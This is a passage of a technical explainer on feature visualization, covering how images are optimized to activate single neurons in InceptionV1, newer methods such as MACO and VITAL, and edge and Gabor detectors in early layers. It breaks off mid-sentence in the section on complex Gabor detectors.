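# Feature visualization of edge detectors and other early-layer neurons, and why pictures of single neurons do not explain complex features

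## Neurons, layers and features in an image-recognition network

Feature visualization is a method for studying artificial neural networks, chiefly those that recognize what is in photographs. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, most often a single neuron, and has a computer gradually adjust an image until that part responds as strongly as possible. The result is a picture, often a strange one, of what the neuron responds to most. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) set out the main ways of doing this in *Feature Visualization* and published pictures for thousands of neurons. Pictures of neurons near the network's input mostly show things people have words for, such as edges, colours, textures and curves. Pictures of deeper neurons are harder to interpret, and some of these neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated.

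A picture of what a neuron responds to most seems to make an edge detector near the network's input easy to identify. It is much less clear that a few thousand such pictures would explain how the network recognizes a dog.

### From a grid of numbers to an activation

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. InceptionV1, the Google network on which researchers have done most of this work, takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so its input is 224 × 224 × 3, or 150,528 numbers. Nobody has managed to write by hand a rule that turns such a grid into the word "cat", and Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) starts from this difficulty. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, about 6.8 million in InceptionV1. During training, a program feeds batches of labelled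 photographs through the chain and, after each batch, shifts every adjustable number a little in the direction that would have improved the answers.

The network computes in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A convolutional layer uses a filter, a small block of numbers called weights. The computer lays the filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products. A large input raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The computer then adds the filter's bias, a number that is the same for every image. It repeats this calculation as it slides the filter across the whole grid. This sliding is the convolution, and the size of each move is the stride.

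One step remains. If the total is negative, the computer replaces it with zero; otherwise it leaves the total alone. This operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In symbols, with x for the numbers in the patch, w for the weights and b for the bias:

a = max(0, w · x + b)

The result, a, is the activation. When it is above zero, people say that the neuron fires.

As a made-up example, a filter for greyscale images has 3 × 3 weights, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, and a bias of −0.5. Over a patch that goes from dark on the left (0.2) to bright on the right (0.9), the products add up to 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.1, and the bias reduces this to 1.6. Over an even grey patch the weights cancel, and the ReLU turns the remaining −0.5 into 0. Over a patch that goes from bright to dark the total is −2.6, which also becomes 0. The filter therefore responds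 to a vertical boundary with its bright side on the right, but its output is the same for an even patch as for the opposite boundary.

Without a step such as the ReLU between them, two layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The ReLU also discards information by replacing every negative value with zero. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined the values of one InceptionV1 neuron just before the ReLU. They averaged about −200 and were above zero in only 11% of cases. This neuron therefore outputs zero most of the time, and a zero does not show whether it was close to firing.

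### Why one channel counts as one neuron

A layer has many filters, and each produces a grid of activations called a channel. InceptionV1's first layer has 64 filters that move two pixels at a time, so it turns the 224 × 224 × 3 image into a block of 112 × 112 × 64 activations. A filter in a later layer takes input from all the channels of the layer before it, so its weights apply to the outputs of earlier filters instead of to red, green and blue. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture each layer's output as a cube with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel.

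People use the word "neuron" in two ways when describing this cube. Some mean a single cell, which is one filter at one position. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on these methods, uses this meaning and treats a channel as a larger unit made of many neurons. By that count, the first layer alone has 802,816 neurons. But all the cells in a channel share the same weights and bias, and differ only in which patch of the image they cover. It is more natural to treat the channel as one neuron that the network applies repeatedly. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses this second meaning, and says that for one image the network evaluates each neuron hundreds of times on overlapping patches. By this count, the first layer has 64 neurons, and an activation at one position is one neuron's output for one patch.

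Applying the same filter at every position is a design choice that makes sense for photographs. An ear on the left of a picture looks much like an ear on the right, so a filter that is useful in one place should be useful everywhere.

The difference between a cell and a channel matters again when a researcher makes a picture, because the image can be made to raise the activation at a single position or across the whole channel. *Feature Visualization* mostly uses whole channels. In the early layers, each position depends on only a small part of the image, so the channel version repeats the same small motif across the frame, as *Feature Visualization — Appendix* explains. The repetition comes from the method and does not mean that the neuron needs a repeating pattern to fire.

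### InceptionV1 and the names of its parts

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced the network as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They trained it on the part of ImageNet used for a yearly contest, about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Some labels are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Seven copies of the network, with their predictions combined, won the 2014 contest, and the correct label was missing from their five best guesses for 6.67% of the test photographs. The labels name only the main subject of each photograph, and nothing in the training data marks edges or curves, so any neuron that responds to edges does so because this helped the network label photographs.

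The network is small and old by now, and researchers no longer study it for its accuracy. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though the researchers did not yet know why. Readers should be a little careful, because a network chosen for its easily read neurons is a favourable case.

InceptionV1 does max pooling between some of its layers. The computer slides a window of 3 × 3 positions over each channel, two positions at a time, and keeps only the largest activation in each window. Pooling has no weights. It halves the width and height of the grid, so later layers process fewer positions and represent location less precisely.

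Pooling and convolution together settle how much of the photograph can affect a neuron's activation at one position. That region is its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula for its width r:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁

The sum covers all layers up to and including the one in question, pooling layers among them; kₗ is the width of the filter or window in layer l, and s is the stride. A filter k cells wide adds k − 1 cells to the width, and each added cell counts for as many pixels as the product of the earlier strides. In InceptionV1 the first filters are 7 pixels wide, so r is 7. The pooling window after them adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, bringing r to 11. Two layers later, a 3 × 3 filter adds 2 × 4 = 8 pixels, bringing r to 19.

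The table lists the five early layers. The filter sizes, channels and grids come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the last column is calculated with the formula.

| Layer | Filters | Channels | Grid of positions | Receptive field, pixels across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 × 7, stride 2 | 64 | 112 × 112 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1 × 1 | 64 | 56 × 56 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3 × 3 | 192 | 56 × 56 | 19 |
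| mixed3a | several sizes | 256 | 28 × 28 | up to 59 |
| mixed3b | several sizes | 480 | 28 × 28 | up to 91 |

A 1 × 1 filter covers one position but spans every channel of the previous layer, so it can combine the 64 neurons at that position into a new feature.

From mixed3a onwards, each layer is an Inception module, which runs several sizes of filter side by side on the same input and stacks the results. In mixed3a, 64 of the 256 channels come from 1 × 1 filters, 128 from 3 × 3 filters, 32 from 5 × 5 filters, and 32 from a pooling step followed by 1 × 1 filters. A neuron in the 1 × 1 group depends on a region of the image 27 pixels across, while one in the 5 × 5 group depends on a region 59 pixels across, so the table gives only the largest receptive field for each of these layers.

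The five layers have 1,056 neurons in total. By convention, this count excludes the 1 × 1 filters that reduce the number of channels before the larger filters in each module to save computation, though it includes conv2d1, which does the same job for conv2d2. To study the connections into a module, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the weights of these 1 × 1 filters by those of the larger filter and treats the result as one set of weights, noting that this skips a ReLU.

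Another pooling step leads to mixed4a through mixed4e, which have 512, 512, 512, 528 and 832 channels on a 14 × 14 grid. By mixed4b, the widest receptive field is 235 pixels across, wider than the whole image. One more pooling step leads to mixed5a and mixed5b, which have 832 and 1,024 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. The network then averages each of the last 1,024 channels over its grid, and a final layer of weights turns the averages into 1,000 scores, one for each label.

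In a layer name such as "mixed4e", the digit gives the group of modules between two pooling steps, and the letter gives the place within the group. A neuron's name adds its channel number, so "mixed4e, 55" is channel 55 of the 832 in mixed4e. The same neuron also appears as "4e:55" or "Layer mixed4e, Unit 55". The number is only an index, and neurons with neighbouring numbers need not have anything in common. This neuron comes up often because Olah and colleagues describe it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things.

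### Neuron, feature and detector

A neuron is a part of the network, made up of weights, a bias and a ReLU. Anyone who has the network's file can compute the neuron's activation for any image without interpreting anything.

A feature is a property of images that the network represents, such as a vertical edge, a curve that bends to the left, or a floppy ear. One neuron or several in combination may represent it. The glossary of *Zoom In* uses the term more broadly, for any function that turns the input into a single number, so a neuron is itself a feature. Olah and colleagues reserve "meaningful feature" for one that tracks a property someone can put into words. Much of the argument over whether networks "have" meaningful features depends on this definition.

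Calling a neuron a detector means claiming that it tracks a certain feature, and the claim can be false. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that neuron 379 in mixed3b responds to the curve of a clock's rim, although it would be easy to label it a clock detector because many of the photographs that activate it most strongly are of clocks. They also set out three conditions for a detector. The feature itself has to cause the activation, rather than something that tends to appear alongside it. The neuron should respond to the feature across many colours, textures and sizes. It should not also respond to unrelated features. Evidence for one condition is not evidence for the others, and a picture made by optimization bears mainly on the first.

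Some researchers measure how well a channel matches a concept instead of relying on judgement. Network Dissection, a method that David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues published in 2017, uses about 60,000 images on which people have marked objects, parts, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. A program finds the areas of those images where a channel's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then measures how much these areas overlap with the areas marked as, for example, "dog", and divides the overlap by the total area covered by either. *Learned Features* reports that Bau, Zhou and colleagues call the channel a detector if the result is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since a channel can pass it even when 95% of the combined area is outside the overlap. The chapter's example of a dog detector, from layer 4e of an Inception network, scores 0.203.

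Even with such a low bar, neurons and features do not match one to one. In VGG, another image classifier trained on ImageNet, 95 channels count as dog detectors, and 91 of them are in a single late layer of 512 channels. In that layer, 193 channels match none of the more than 1,000 concepts that people had marked.

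## How an image is made that activates one neuron

Network Dissection can match a neuron only to concepts that people have already labeled in its images, so many neurons are left without a description. Feature visualization needs only the trained network and a way to calculate how a neuron's activation changes when the image changes.

### Starting from noise

The computer fills an image with random pixel values and runs it through the network. It then works backwards through the layers with backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, to obtain the gradient. The gradient holds one number for each of the 150,528 numbers in the image: how fast the activation would rise if that number rose slightly. Training uses gradients to change the weights while the photographs stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The computer adds a small multiple of the gradient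 to the image, runs the new image through the network, and repeats. With η for the size of the step:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

With the 3 × 3 filter from the previous section, an even grey patch where every pixel is 0.5 gives a total of −0.5 before the ReLU. The gradient of this total equals the filter's weights, which are +1 for pixels in the right column, 0 for the middle and −1 for the left. One step of 0.1 brightens the right column to 0.6 and darkens the left to 0.4. This raises the total to 0.1, so the neuron fires. Deeper in a network, the gradient also depends on the image, because changing the pixels switches some ReLUs on and others off. The computer therefore has to recalculate the gradient after every step.

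If the computer had used the output after the ReLU, the search would never have started, because that output stays at zero when the grey patch is changed slightly. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method under the name "activation maximization". It maximized the total before the nonlinearity, which in its networks was an S-shaped function rather than a ReLU. Erhan and colleagues also had to stop the image from growing without limit, since brightening the right column would always raise the filter's total. After each step they rescaled the image so that its norm, the square root of its summed squared pixel values, equalled the average in their dataset.

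Most later work uses a penalty instead of a fixed norm:

x* = arg max [ a(x) − λ R(x) ]

Here x* is the finished image, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less acceptable by some chosen standard, and λ sets how much that penalty counts against the activation.

The search may not find the best image, because it stops where no small change increases the neuron's activation, and there may be many such places. Erhan and colleagues started from nine random images for each neuron they tested and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Their networks were small, with three layers trained on handwritten digits or on 12 × 12 patches of natural images, so the same may not be true of every neuron in a network like InceptionV1.

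### What to maximize

The quantity a(x) need not be a single activation. *Feature Visualization* lists five choices.

| Target | Quantity to maximize | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| One position | One neuron's activation at one place in the grid | The pattern once, in one place |
| Channel | The same neuron's activations over the whole grid | The pattern repeated, or spread across the frame |
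| Layer | The squares of all activations in the layer | Whatever the layer as a whole responds to |
| Class score | The network's score for one label, before conversion to a probability | Evidence for that label |
| Class probability | The probability of that label | Evidence for the label, or the absence of evidence for others |

When the target is a single position, a search that changes pixels directly leaves everything outside the receptive field as noise. The layer objective squares each activation a, and the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a. The neurons that already respond most strongly therefore get the most weight, so any hint of a pattern grows.

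Maximizing a label's score and maximizing its probability are similar objectives that behave differently. A network converts its scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all labels. If the wanted label has a score of 2 and the other 999 labels have 0, its probability is about 0.7%. If the search lowers the other scores to −5 and leaves the wanted one alone, the probability rises to about 52%, with no more evidence for the label than before. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose scores for this reason, and when they tried probabilities the pictures were less clear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got less clear pictures from probabilities but were less sure why. It may simply be harder to search through the softmax.

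### Why the plain search produces noise

Without a penalty, the method doesn't really work on image classifiers. The neuron's activation rises, but the image fills with fine, meaningless speckle, even when the step size is carefully tuned. A long search also tends to bring out some of what the neuron detects, under a layer of noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert connect this noise to adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways a person barely notices but that change the network's answer.

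"Feature Visualization" (Olah et al., 2017) attributes much of the high-frequency noise in these images to strides and pooling, though the cause is not fully understood. For example, InceptionV1's first filters are 7 pixels wide and have a stride of 2, so each pixel lies under either four or three filter positions along each axis, and under 16, 12 or 9 in two dimensions. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from every position that covers it, so gradients differ systematically between neighbouring pixels, in a checkerboard pattern. Max pooling adds to the unevenness because it passes the gradient back only to the largest activation in each window. Over many optimization steps, these differences build up into a fine grid in the image.

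*Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of directions that stand for concepts, reports that optimizing an image without safeguards still often produces high-frequency artefacts, which are patterns where brightness changes quickly across the image.

### Penalties, shifts and learned priors

The weakest remedies act on the fine detail directly. Total variation, a common choice for R(x), adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalizes a speckled image much more than a smooth one. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both also suppress real detail, especially edges, which is a problem when the neuron under study is an edge detector. A bilateral filter preserves more of this detail because it smooths within regions but not across sharp boundaries.

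Another approach is to require that the image still activate the neuron after small random changes. Before each step, the computer shifts, rotates or resizes the image and calculates the gradient for the altered version. A speckle that depends on exact alignment with the network's two-pixel stride loses its effect when the image moves by one pixel, while an edge or a patch of fur still activates the neuron. Even slight movements help a great deal, especially when combined with some limit on high frequencies.

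The strongest remedies use a learned prior, a second model trained on real images. One version uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and searches over those numbers instead of the pixels. This produces the most lifelike pictures, but a generator trained on photographs tends to draw things found in photographs, whatever the neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity, warns that a face in the picture may come from the generator and not from the model under study.

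A simple penalty is less intrusive, but it still biases the image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximizing a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The factor exp(−λR(x)) in effect sets which images are likely before the neuron's activation is considered. Total variation assumes that images are smooth, so some of the smoothness in the result comes from that assumption. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) penalizes bright pixels specifically to get dark backgrounds. This may suit pictures of cells, but the dark background should not be read as a finding about the network.

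### Searching among waves instead of pixels

Much of the 2017 method's quality comes from a change in how the computer stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of different widths and orientations, and the Fourier transform gives the strength and position of each one. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones, because neighbouring pixels are usually alike. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert rescaled the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy in natural images, then let the computer adjust the waves instead of the pixels.

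Write z for the adjustable numbers, w for the scaling factors (large for broad waves, small for fine ones) and F⁻¹ for the step that turns waves back into pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Backpropagating through this formula multiplies the gradient for z by w, and converting the change in z into an image multiplies it by w again. Compared with a search over pixels, plain gradient ascent therefore scales the change in each wave by w². If w is inversely proportional to frequency, this factor is a hundred times smaller for a wave with ten times the frequency.

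Storing the image as scaled waves changes the direction of steepest ascent, and so the path of the search and the peak it ends up on. In optimization this is called preconditioning. The objective stays the same. As long as no scaling factor is zero, every image corresponds to exactly one set of waves and has the same activation however the computer stores it, so the best image is also the same.

The Fourier transform removes the correlation between neighbouring pixels but not between red, green and blue. To remove that correlation too, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured how the three colours vary together in the training photographs and used the result to define three new colour axes whose values vary independently.

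It is unclear whether optimizing in Fourier space only speeds up the search or also acts as a hidden penalty. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is just slow. But with every other safeguard off, the Fourier version still has less high-frequency noise.

The full recipe in *Feature Visualization* runs for 2,560 steps. In each of them the computer:

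- builds the image from its waves and pads it by 16 pixels;
- shifts it by up to 16 pixels;
- resizes it by a random factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05;
- rotates it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5;
- shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding;
- runs it through the network, works the gradient back to the waves, and updates them.

For the update it uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. Adam is a version of gradient ascent that keeps a running record of past gradients and adapts the step size for each adjustable number. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judged the results by eye and note that a fair comparison between methods is hard because each has its own settings to tune.

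### Made images and photographs

Erhan and colleagues saw two difficulties with a simpler method, which is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most. The researcher has to decide how many photographs to keep and what they have in common. Often only part of each photograph matters, and there is no easy way to see which part.

Optimization avoids the second difficulty because it adds only what raises the activation. Photographs of clocks contain hands and numerals as well as round rims, which is why neuron 379 in mixed3b is easy to mistake for a clock detector. An image optimized from noise should contain numerals only if they raise the activation. The main argument for the method is that it separates what causes a neuron to activate from what merely accompanies those causes. Researchers can also use it to learn things they can't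 learn from any collection of photographs, such as how a given photograph would have to change for a second neuron to fire as well.

The argument weakens as the prior gets stronger, because a model trained on photographs has learned which things tend to appear together. With the strongest priors, the researcher is more or less searching the collection of photographs again.

Photographs have some advantages over optimized images. They are certain to be the kind of image the network has to process, they vary, and they can show weak and moderate responses as well as the strongest. Optimization usually gives a single extreme example per neuron. *Feature Visualization* uses both, forming a guess from the optimized images and checking it against photographs.

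Picking photographs also introduces distortion. Zhou and colleagues point out that when strong responses are rare, most images above a chosen activation cut-off will be only just above it, and a slightly different cut-off can select a different set. Keeping only the top few images avoids this, but then a few extreme images represent all of the neuron's behavior. They demonstrated the cut-off effect in a two-dimensional toy example, where it was modest at low cut-offs.

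### From handwritten digits to DeepDream

Erhan and colleagues worked with networks that had learned without labels. Four years later two groups tackled classifiers trained on ImageNet, in different ways.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus ran a photograph through the network, set every activation in a layer to zero except the one of interest, and passed that one back down to the pixels through a "deconvnet", which applies the network's operations in reverse. The resulting image, made without optimization, shows which parts of that particular photograph account for the activation.

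Simonyan and colleagues returned to optimization and applied it to class scores, with the sum of squared pixel values as the penalty. They started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training photograph, and added that average back at the end. Their pictures jumble several aspects of a class into one frame. They also proved that the deconvnet is nearly the same calculation as the gradient, differing only at the ReLU. There, the gradient passes back wherever the neuron fired on the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet passes a signal back only where that signal is positive.

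The public learned of the technique through DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka presented in *Inceptionism* (2015) on Google's research blog. DeepDream starts from a photograph instead of noise and uses the layer objective, so faint resemblances in the photograph become clear eyes and animals. It also introduced random shifts and a search at several image sizes. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties into an open-source tool, and in 2016 researchers began to use learned generators. The 2017 recipe drew on much of this work, and two of its three developers, Mordvintsev and Olah, had also built DeepDream.

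### What newer methods improve

The 2017 recipe does not work well on newer, deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made pictures for all 1,000 labels with a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. The pictures had far more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. Pictures made with the older VGG and LeNet networks did not have this excess.

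MACO fixes the strength of every wave in the image at its average over natural photographs and changes only the phase, meaning where each wave's stripes fall. People recognize objects mainly from phase, so changing it can still produce almost any picture. The search has half as many numbers to adjust and needs only 256 steps and two random alterations, cropping and added noise.

Fel and colleagues tested whether six other classifiers would recognize pictures made for a given label. For pictures from one network, ResNetV2, the six were right 82% to 97% of the time with MACO and 20% to 64% with the 2017 recipe. In a second experiment, which used only final-layer neurons, they showed 174 people pictures made for a neuron, along with two copies of a photograph that each had a different part covered, and asked which copy would activate the neuron more. People did better with MACO. With the 2017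 recipe, they did not do significantly better than people who saw no pictures.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes an image whose activations match those of real images, instead of maximizing the target's activation. The real images are photographs of the class or, for a neuron inside the network, the image patches that activate it most. In a few selected layers, the method sorts each channel's activations for the real images and for the generated image, then changes the generated image until the two sorted lists match. This discourages repeating a pattern across the image, because the repetition would produce too many high activations. For neurons inside the network, the method also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the target, so that the picture for a beak detector doesn't include the grass behind the bird.

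The table gives the results for ResNet50, one of the five networks used to make pictures for ImageNet labels. CLIP is a separate model that matches images to text descriptions.

| Images | ResNet50 gives the intended label | CLIP gives the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | not reported | 69% |
| 2017 recipe | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion, an earlier statistics-matching method | 100% | 30% |
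| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |

In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures also got higher ratings, and the labels that people wrote for them unprompted were closer to the true class. The evidence for neurons inside the network is less convincing, because people rated how well a picture matched the patches that activate the neuron most, and VITAL takes its statistics from such patches. VITAL is also slower for these neurons, taking two to three minutes per picture compared with about 40 seconds for a class. Optimization was attractive because it separates what activates a neuron from what only appears alongside it. VITAL loses some of this separation because it copies real images, although the weighting is meant to limit this.

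Other recent methods use diffusion models, image generators that start from noise and remove it in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes a fixed diffusion model produce an image with a high activation. Zhou and colleagues object that prompts can produce only what words can describe, which suits class labels better than features inside a network. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses no prompt and adds the gradient of the activation at every step of noise removal.

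EnergyDPS draws samples from the distribution instead of searching for the most probable image. A second reason for this design is that the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. For example, if each of 150,528 pixel values is independent random noise with a spread of 1, the most probable image is blank, yet practically every image drawn this way lies about 388 units from blank.

Zhou and colleagues tuned each method to reach a similar activation on 100 randomly chosen learned features of the vision model DINOv3. Four people and two AI models then rated sets of four pictures from 1 to 4 without knowing which method had made them. The people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, MACO 1.92 and the prompt-based DiffExplainer 1.95. However, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer scored almost the same on one of two automatic measures of image quality. EnergyDPS is also slower and needs more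 memory than ordinary optimization. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide evidence that matters to the model but looks unnatural.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, train a network to arrange image descriptions so that those with high and low activations gather around two different centres. They then move a photograph's description towards one of the centres and have a diffusion model draw the result, so they don't need a separate search for each picture. They compared this method with an earlier one on seven regions of the human visual cortex. It was better at lowering the predicted activity in all seven, but better at raising it in only three.

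These methods are hard to rank because each group chose its own networks and tests, and Görgün and colleagues say the field still lacks agreed measures. Their gains are mostly for class labels and deep features. For the early layers of InceptionV1, the 2017 recipe probably works almost as well, and the well-known pictures of that network's edge and curve detectors were made with that recipe or similar ones.

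## Edge detectors in the first layers

In image processing, an edge is a line across which brightness changes sharply. An edge detector is a neuron that activates strongly when an edge crosses its receptive field at a particular orientation, with the brighter area on a particular side. Its activation is low or zero for a patch of uniform brightness, for an edge at right angles to that orientation, and for the same edge with light and dark swapped. The 3 × 3 filter from the earlier sections meets this definition.

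### One filter by hand

The filter's weights are −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Ignoring the bias, a patch with 1s in its right column and 0s elsewhere gives a total of 3. A uniform patch and a horizontal edge both give 0, because the values within each row are equal.

The weights add up to zero, so an even patch cancels out. They are also constant down each column, so a change from top to bottom has no effect.

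The filter does not distinguish a thin bright line from the border of a large bright area, because setting the middle column of pixels to 1 as well leaves the total at 3. It also responds to gradual changes in brightness over a wide range of orientations. Suppose brightness rises by g per pixel in a direction at an angle θ to the horizontal. At column i and row j, each running from −1 to 1, the brightness is g(i cos θ + j sin θ) plus a constant. The filter's total is then 6g cos θ, so a slope that is 60 degrees off still gives half the maximum. Filters that are longer or have several stripes are more selective about sharp lines.

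Engineers designed filters like this long before networks learned them. The best known is Sobel's, which doubles the weights in the middle row. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) applies Sobel's filter as a convolutional layer and points out that the first-layer filters of trained networks often look much like it.

### Gabor filters

The standard description of these learned filters is the Gabor function, a striped pattern that fades out from its centre. Mély and Serre, in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, give the weight at column i and row j, counted from the centre of the filter, as:

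w(i, j) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πu/λ + φ)

where u = i cos θ + j sin θ and v = −i sin θ + j cos θ

Here u is the distance from the centre across the stripes, and v is the distance along them. The cosine makes the stripes and the exponential makes them fade. The formula has five parameters.

| Parameter | What it sets | Effect on the filter |
|---|---|---|
| θ, orientation | The direction in which light and dark alternate | Turns the whole pattern |
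| λ, wavelength | The distance from one bright stripe to the next | Small values suit fine detail, large values broad shading |
| φ, phase | Where the stripes fall relative to the centre | At 0° a bright stripe runs through the centre, which suits a line; at 90° or −90° light meets dark there, which suits an edge |
| σ, width | How far the pattern extends before it fades | A larger width leaves room for more stripes |
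| γ, aspect ratio | How quickly the pattern fades along the stripes compared with across them | Below 1, the stripes are long |

The 3 × 3 filter is a special case. With θ = 0°, λ = 4 pixels and φ = −90°, the cosine is −1, 0 and 1 in the three columns. With γ = 0, the pattern does not fade along the stripes, so all three rows are the same. The remaining fade, across the stripes, only multiplies every weight by the same number. Raising γ until the outer rows have half the weight of the middle row gives Sobel's filter.

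Shifting a Gabor filter's phase by 180° swaps light and dark, which is the same as multiplying every weight by −1. Because of the ReLU, a single filter outputs zero for every edge of the opposite polarity, and trained networks almost always have a second filter that is close to the negative of the first and responds to those edges.

### What the first layer of InceptionV1 contains

In 2020 Olah and colleagues sorted all 1,056 neurons of InceptionV1's five early layers into families, using feature visualizations, dataset examples and the weights connecting each neuron to the layers before and after it. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about the survey, 85% of the filters in conv2d0 (about 54 of 64) are either line detectors, also called Gabor filters, or colour-contrast detectors. The sorting was partly a matter of judgement. Olah and colleagues spent only a few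 minutes on many of the neurons, and regard some of the families as categories of convenience.

A colour-contrast detector responds to one colour on one side of its patch and a roughly complementary colour on the other, such as yellow beside blue. The 3 × 3 filter can be adapted to detect this edge. Yellow light on a screen is red plus green, so each pixel in the left column gets weights of 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue. The right column has the opposite signs, and the middle column stays at 0. With pure yellow on the left and pure blue on the right, each row contributes 1 + 1 and the total is 6. A black-and-white edge gives 0, because black, white and grey have equal amounts of red, green and blue, so the three weights at each pixel cancel. A Gabor filter with equal weights for the three colours could instead miss a boundary between a yellow and a blue of the same total brightness.

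Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, borrow the term "opponent" from neuroscience for this arrangement. A neuron is opponent to a kind of stimulus if one example excites the neuron and another inhibits it. The black-and-white edge filter is opponent in space, and the yellow–blue filter is opponent in both space and colour. In practice the two families overlap, and Harris and colleagues note that the first layer of ZFNet, another well-known classifier, mixes edge and colour information.

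InceptionV1's first-layer filters are also untidier than those of most image classifiers. Many only roughly resemble a clean Gabor pattern or pair of colours. Olah and colleagues suspect, but had no way of testing, that too little of the gradient reached the earliest layers during training. The network is older than the widespread use of batch normalization, which rescales activations within a layer during training, and of the Adam optimizer, and both make deep networks easier to train.

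### Why the picture is the filter

For a neuron in the first layer, the total before the ReLU is w · x + b, a linear function of the patch x. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives its maximum exactly. With |w| and |x| for the norms, or lengths, of the filter and the patch:

w · x ≤ |w| |x|

The two sides are equal only when x is a positive multiple of w. Among all patches with a fixed length |x| = ρ, the best is therefore

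x* = ρ w / |w|

and its total is ρ|w| + b. Erhan and colleagues used this fact as the starting point for activation maximization: in the first layer, the input that activates a neuron most is proportional to the filter itself.

The patch with 1s in its right column has a length of √3 and gives a total of 3. The best patch of the same length has −0.71 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 0.71 in the right, and gives 4.24. Negative values are darker than a reference grey, because networks usually subtract an average brightness from each image first.

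Finding this image does not require optimization. A first-layer neuron in InceptionV1 has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, which can be displayed directly as a small colour picture. This picture is also more faithful than an optimized image, which depends on the constraint the researcher sets. If the only constraint is that every pixel must lie between black and white, the neuron's weighted sum is highest when pixels are white where the weight is positive and black where it is negative. The resulting image shows only the signs of the weights, so the faint outer stripes of a Gabor filter look as strong as the central ones.

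With the weights in hand, a picture says almost everything about the neuron. Its activation for any patch is

a = max(0, |w| |x| cos α + b)

where α is the angle between the patch and the filter, treated as lists of numbers. A patch that resembles the filter has a small α and a high activation, and one that has nothing in common with it has an α of 90 degrees. The picture fixes α for every possible patch. This is a much stronger position than knowing one image that a neuron likes, and it holds only because the function is linear up to the ReLU.

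A neuron's picture does not show the length of its filter, which sets how steeply the activation rises, or its bias, which sets where the rise starts. Suppose two neurons have the 3 × 3 filter, one with a bias of −0.5 and the other with −2. On an edge whose bright side exceeds the dark side by c, each has a total of 3c + b, where b is its bias. The first fires when c is above 0.17, and the second only when c is above 0.67. The first would therefore respond to the border of a soft shadow that does not activate the second, even though their pictures are identical.

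### Complex Gabor detectors

The argument no longer holds one layer later, in conv2d1, whose 1 × 1 filters combine the outputs of the 64 conv2d0 neurons at the same position. Some conv2d1 neurons detect colour contrast and tolerate small shifts, some respond best to broader patterns, and some resemble Gabor filters but are less selective for orientation. The best understood are the complex Gabor detectors, which respond to an edge or stripe at one orientation regardless of its exact position or which side is bright.

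A complex Gabor detector has positive weights for several first-layer filters with similar orientations, including pairs that are negatives of each other. In the simplest case it adds the outputs of w and −w:

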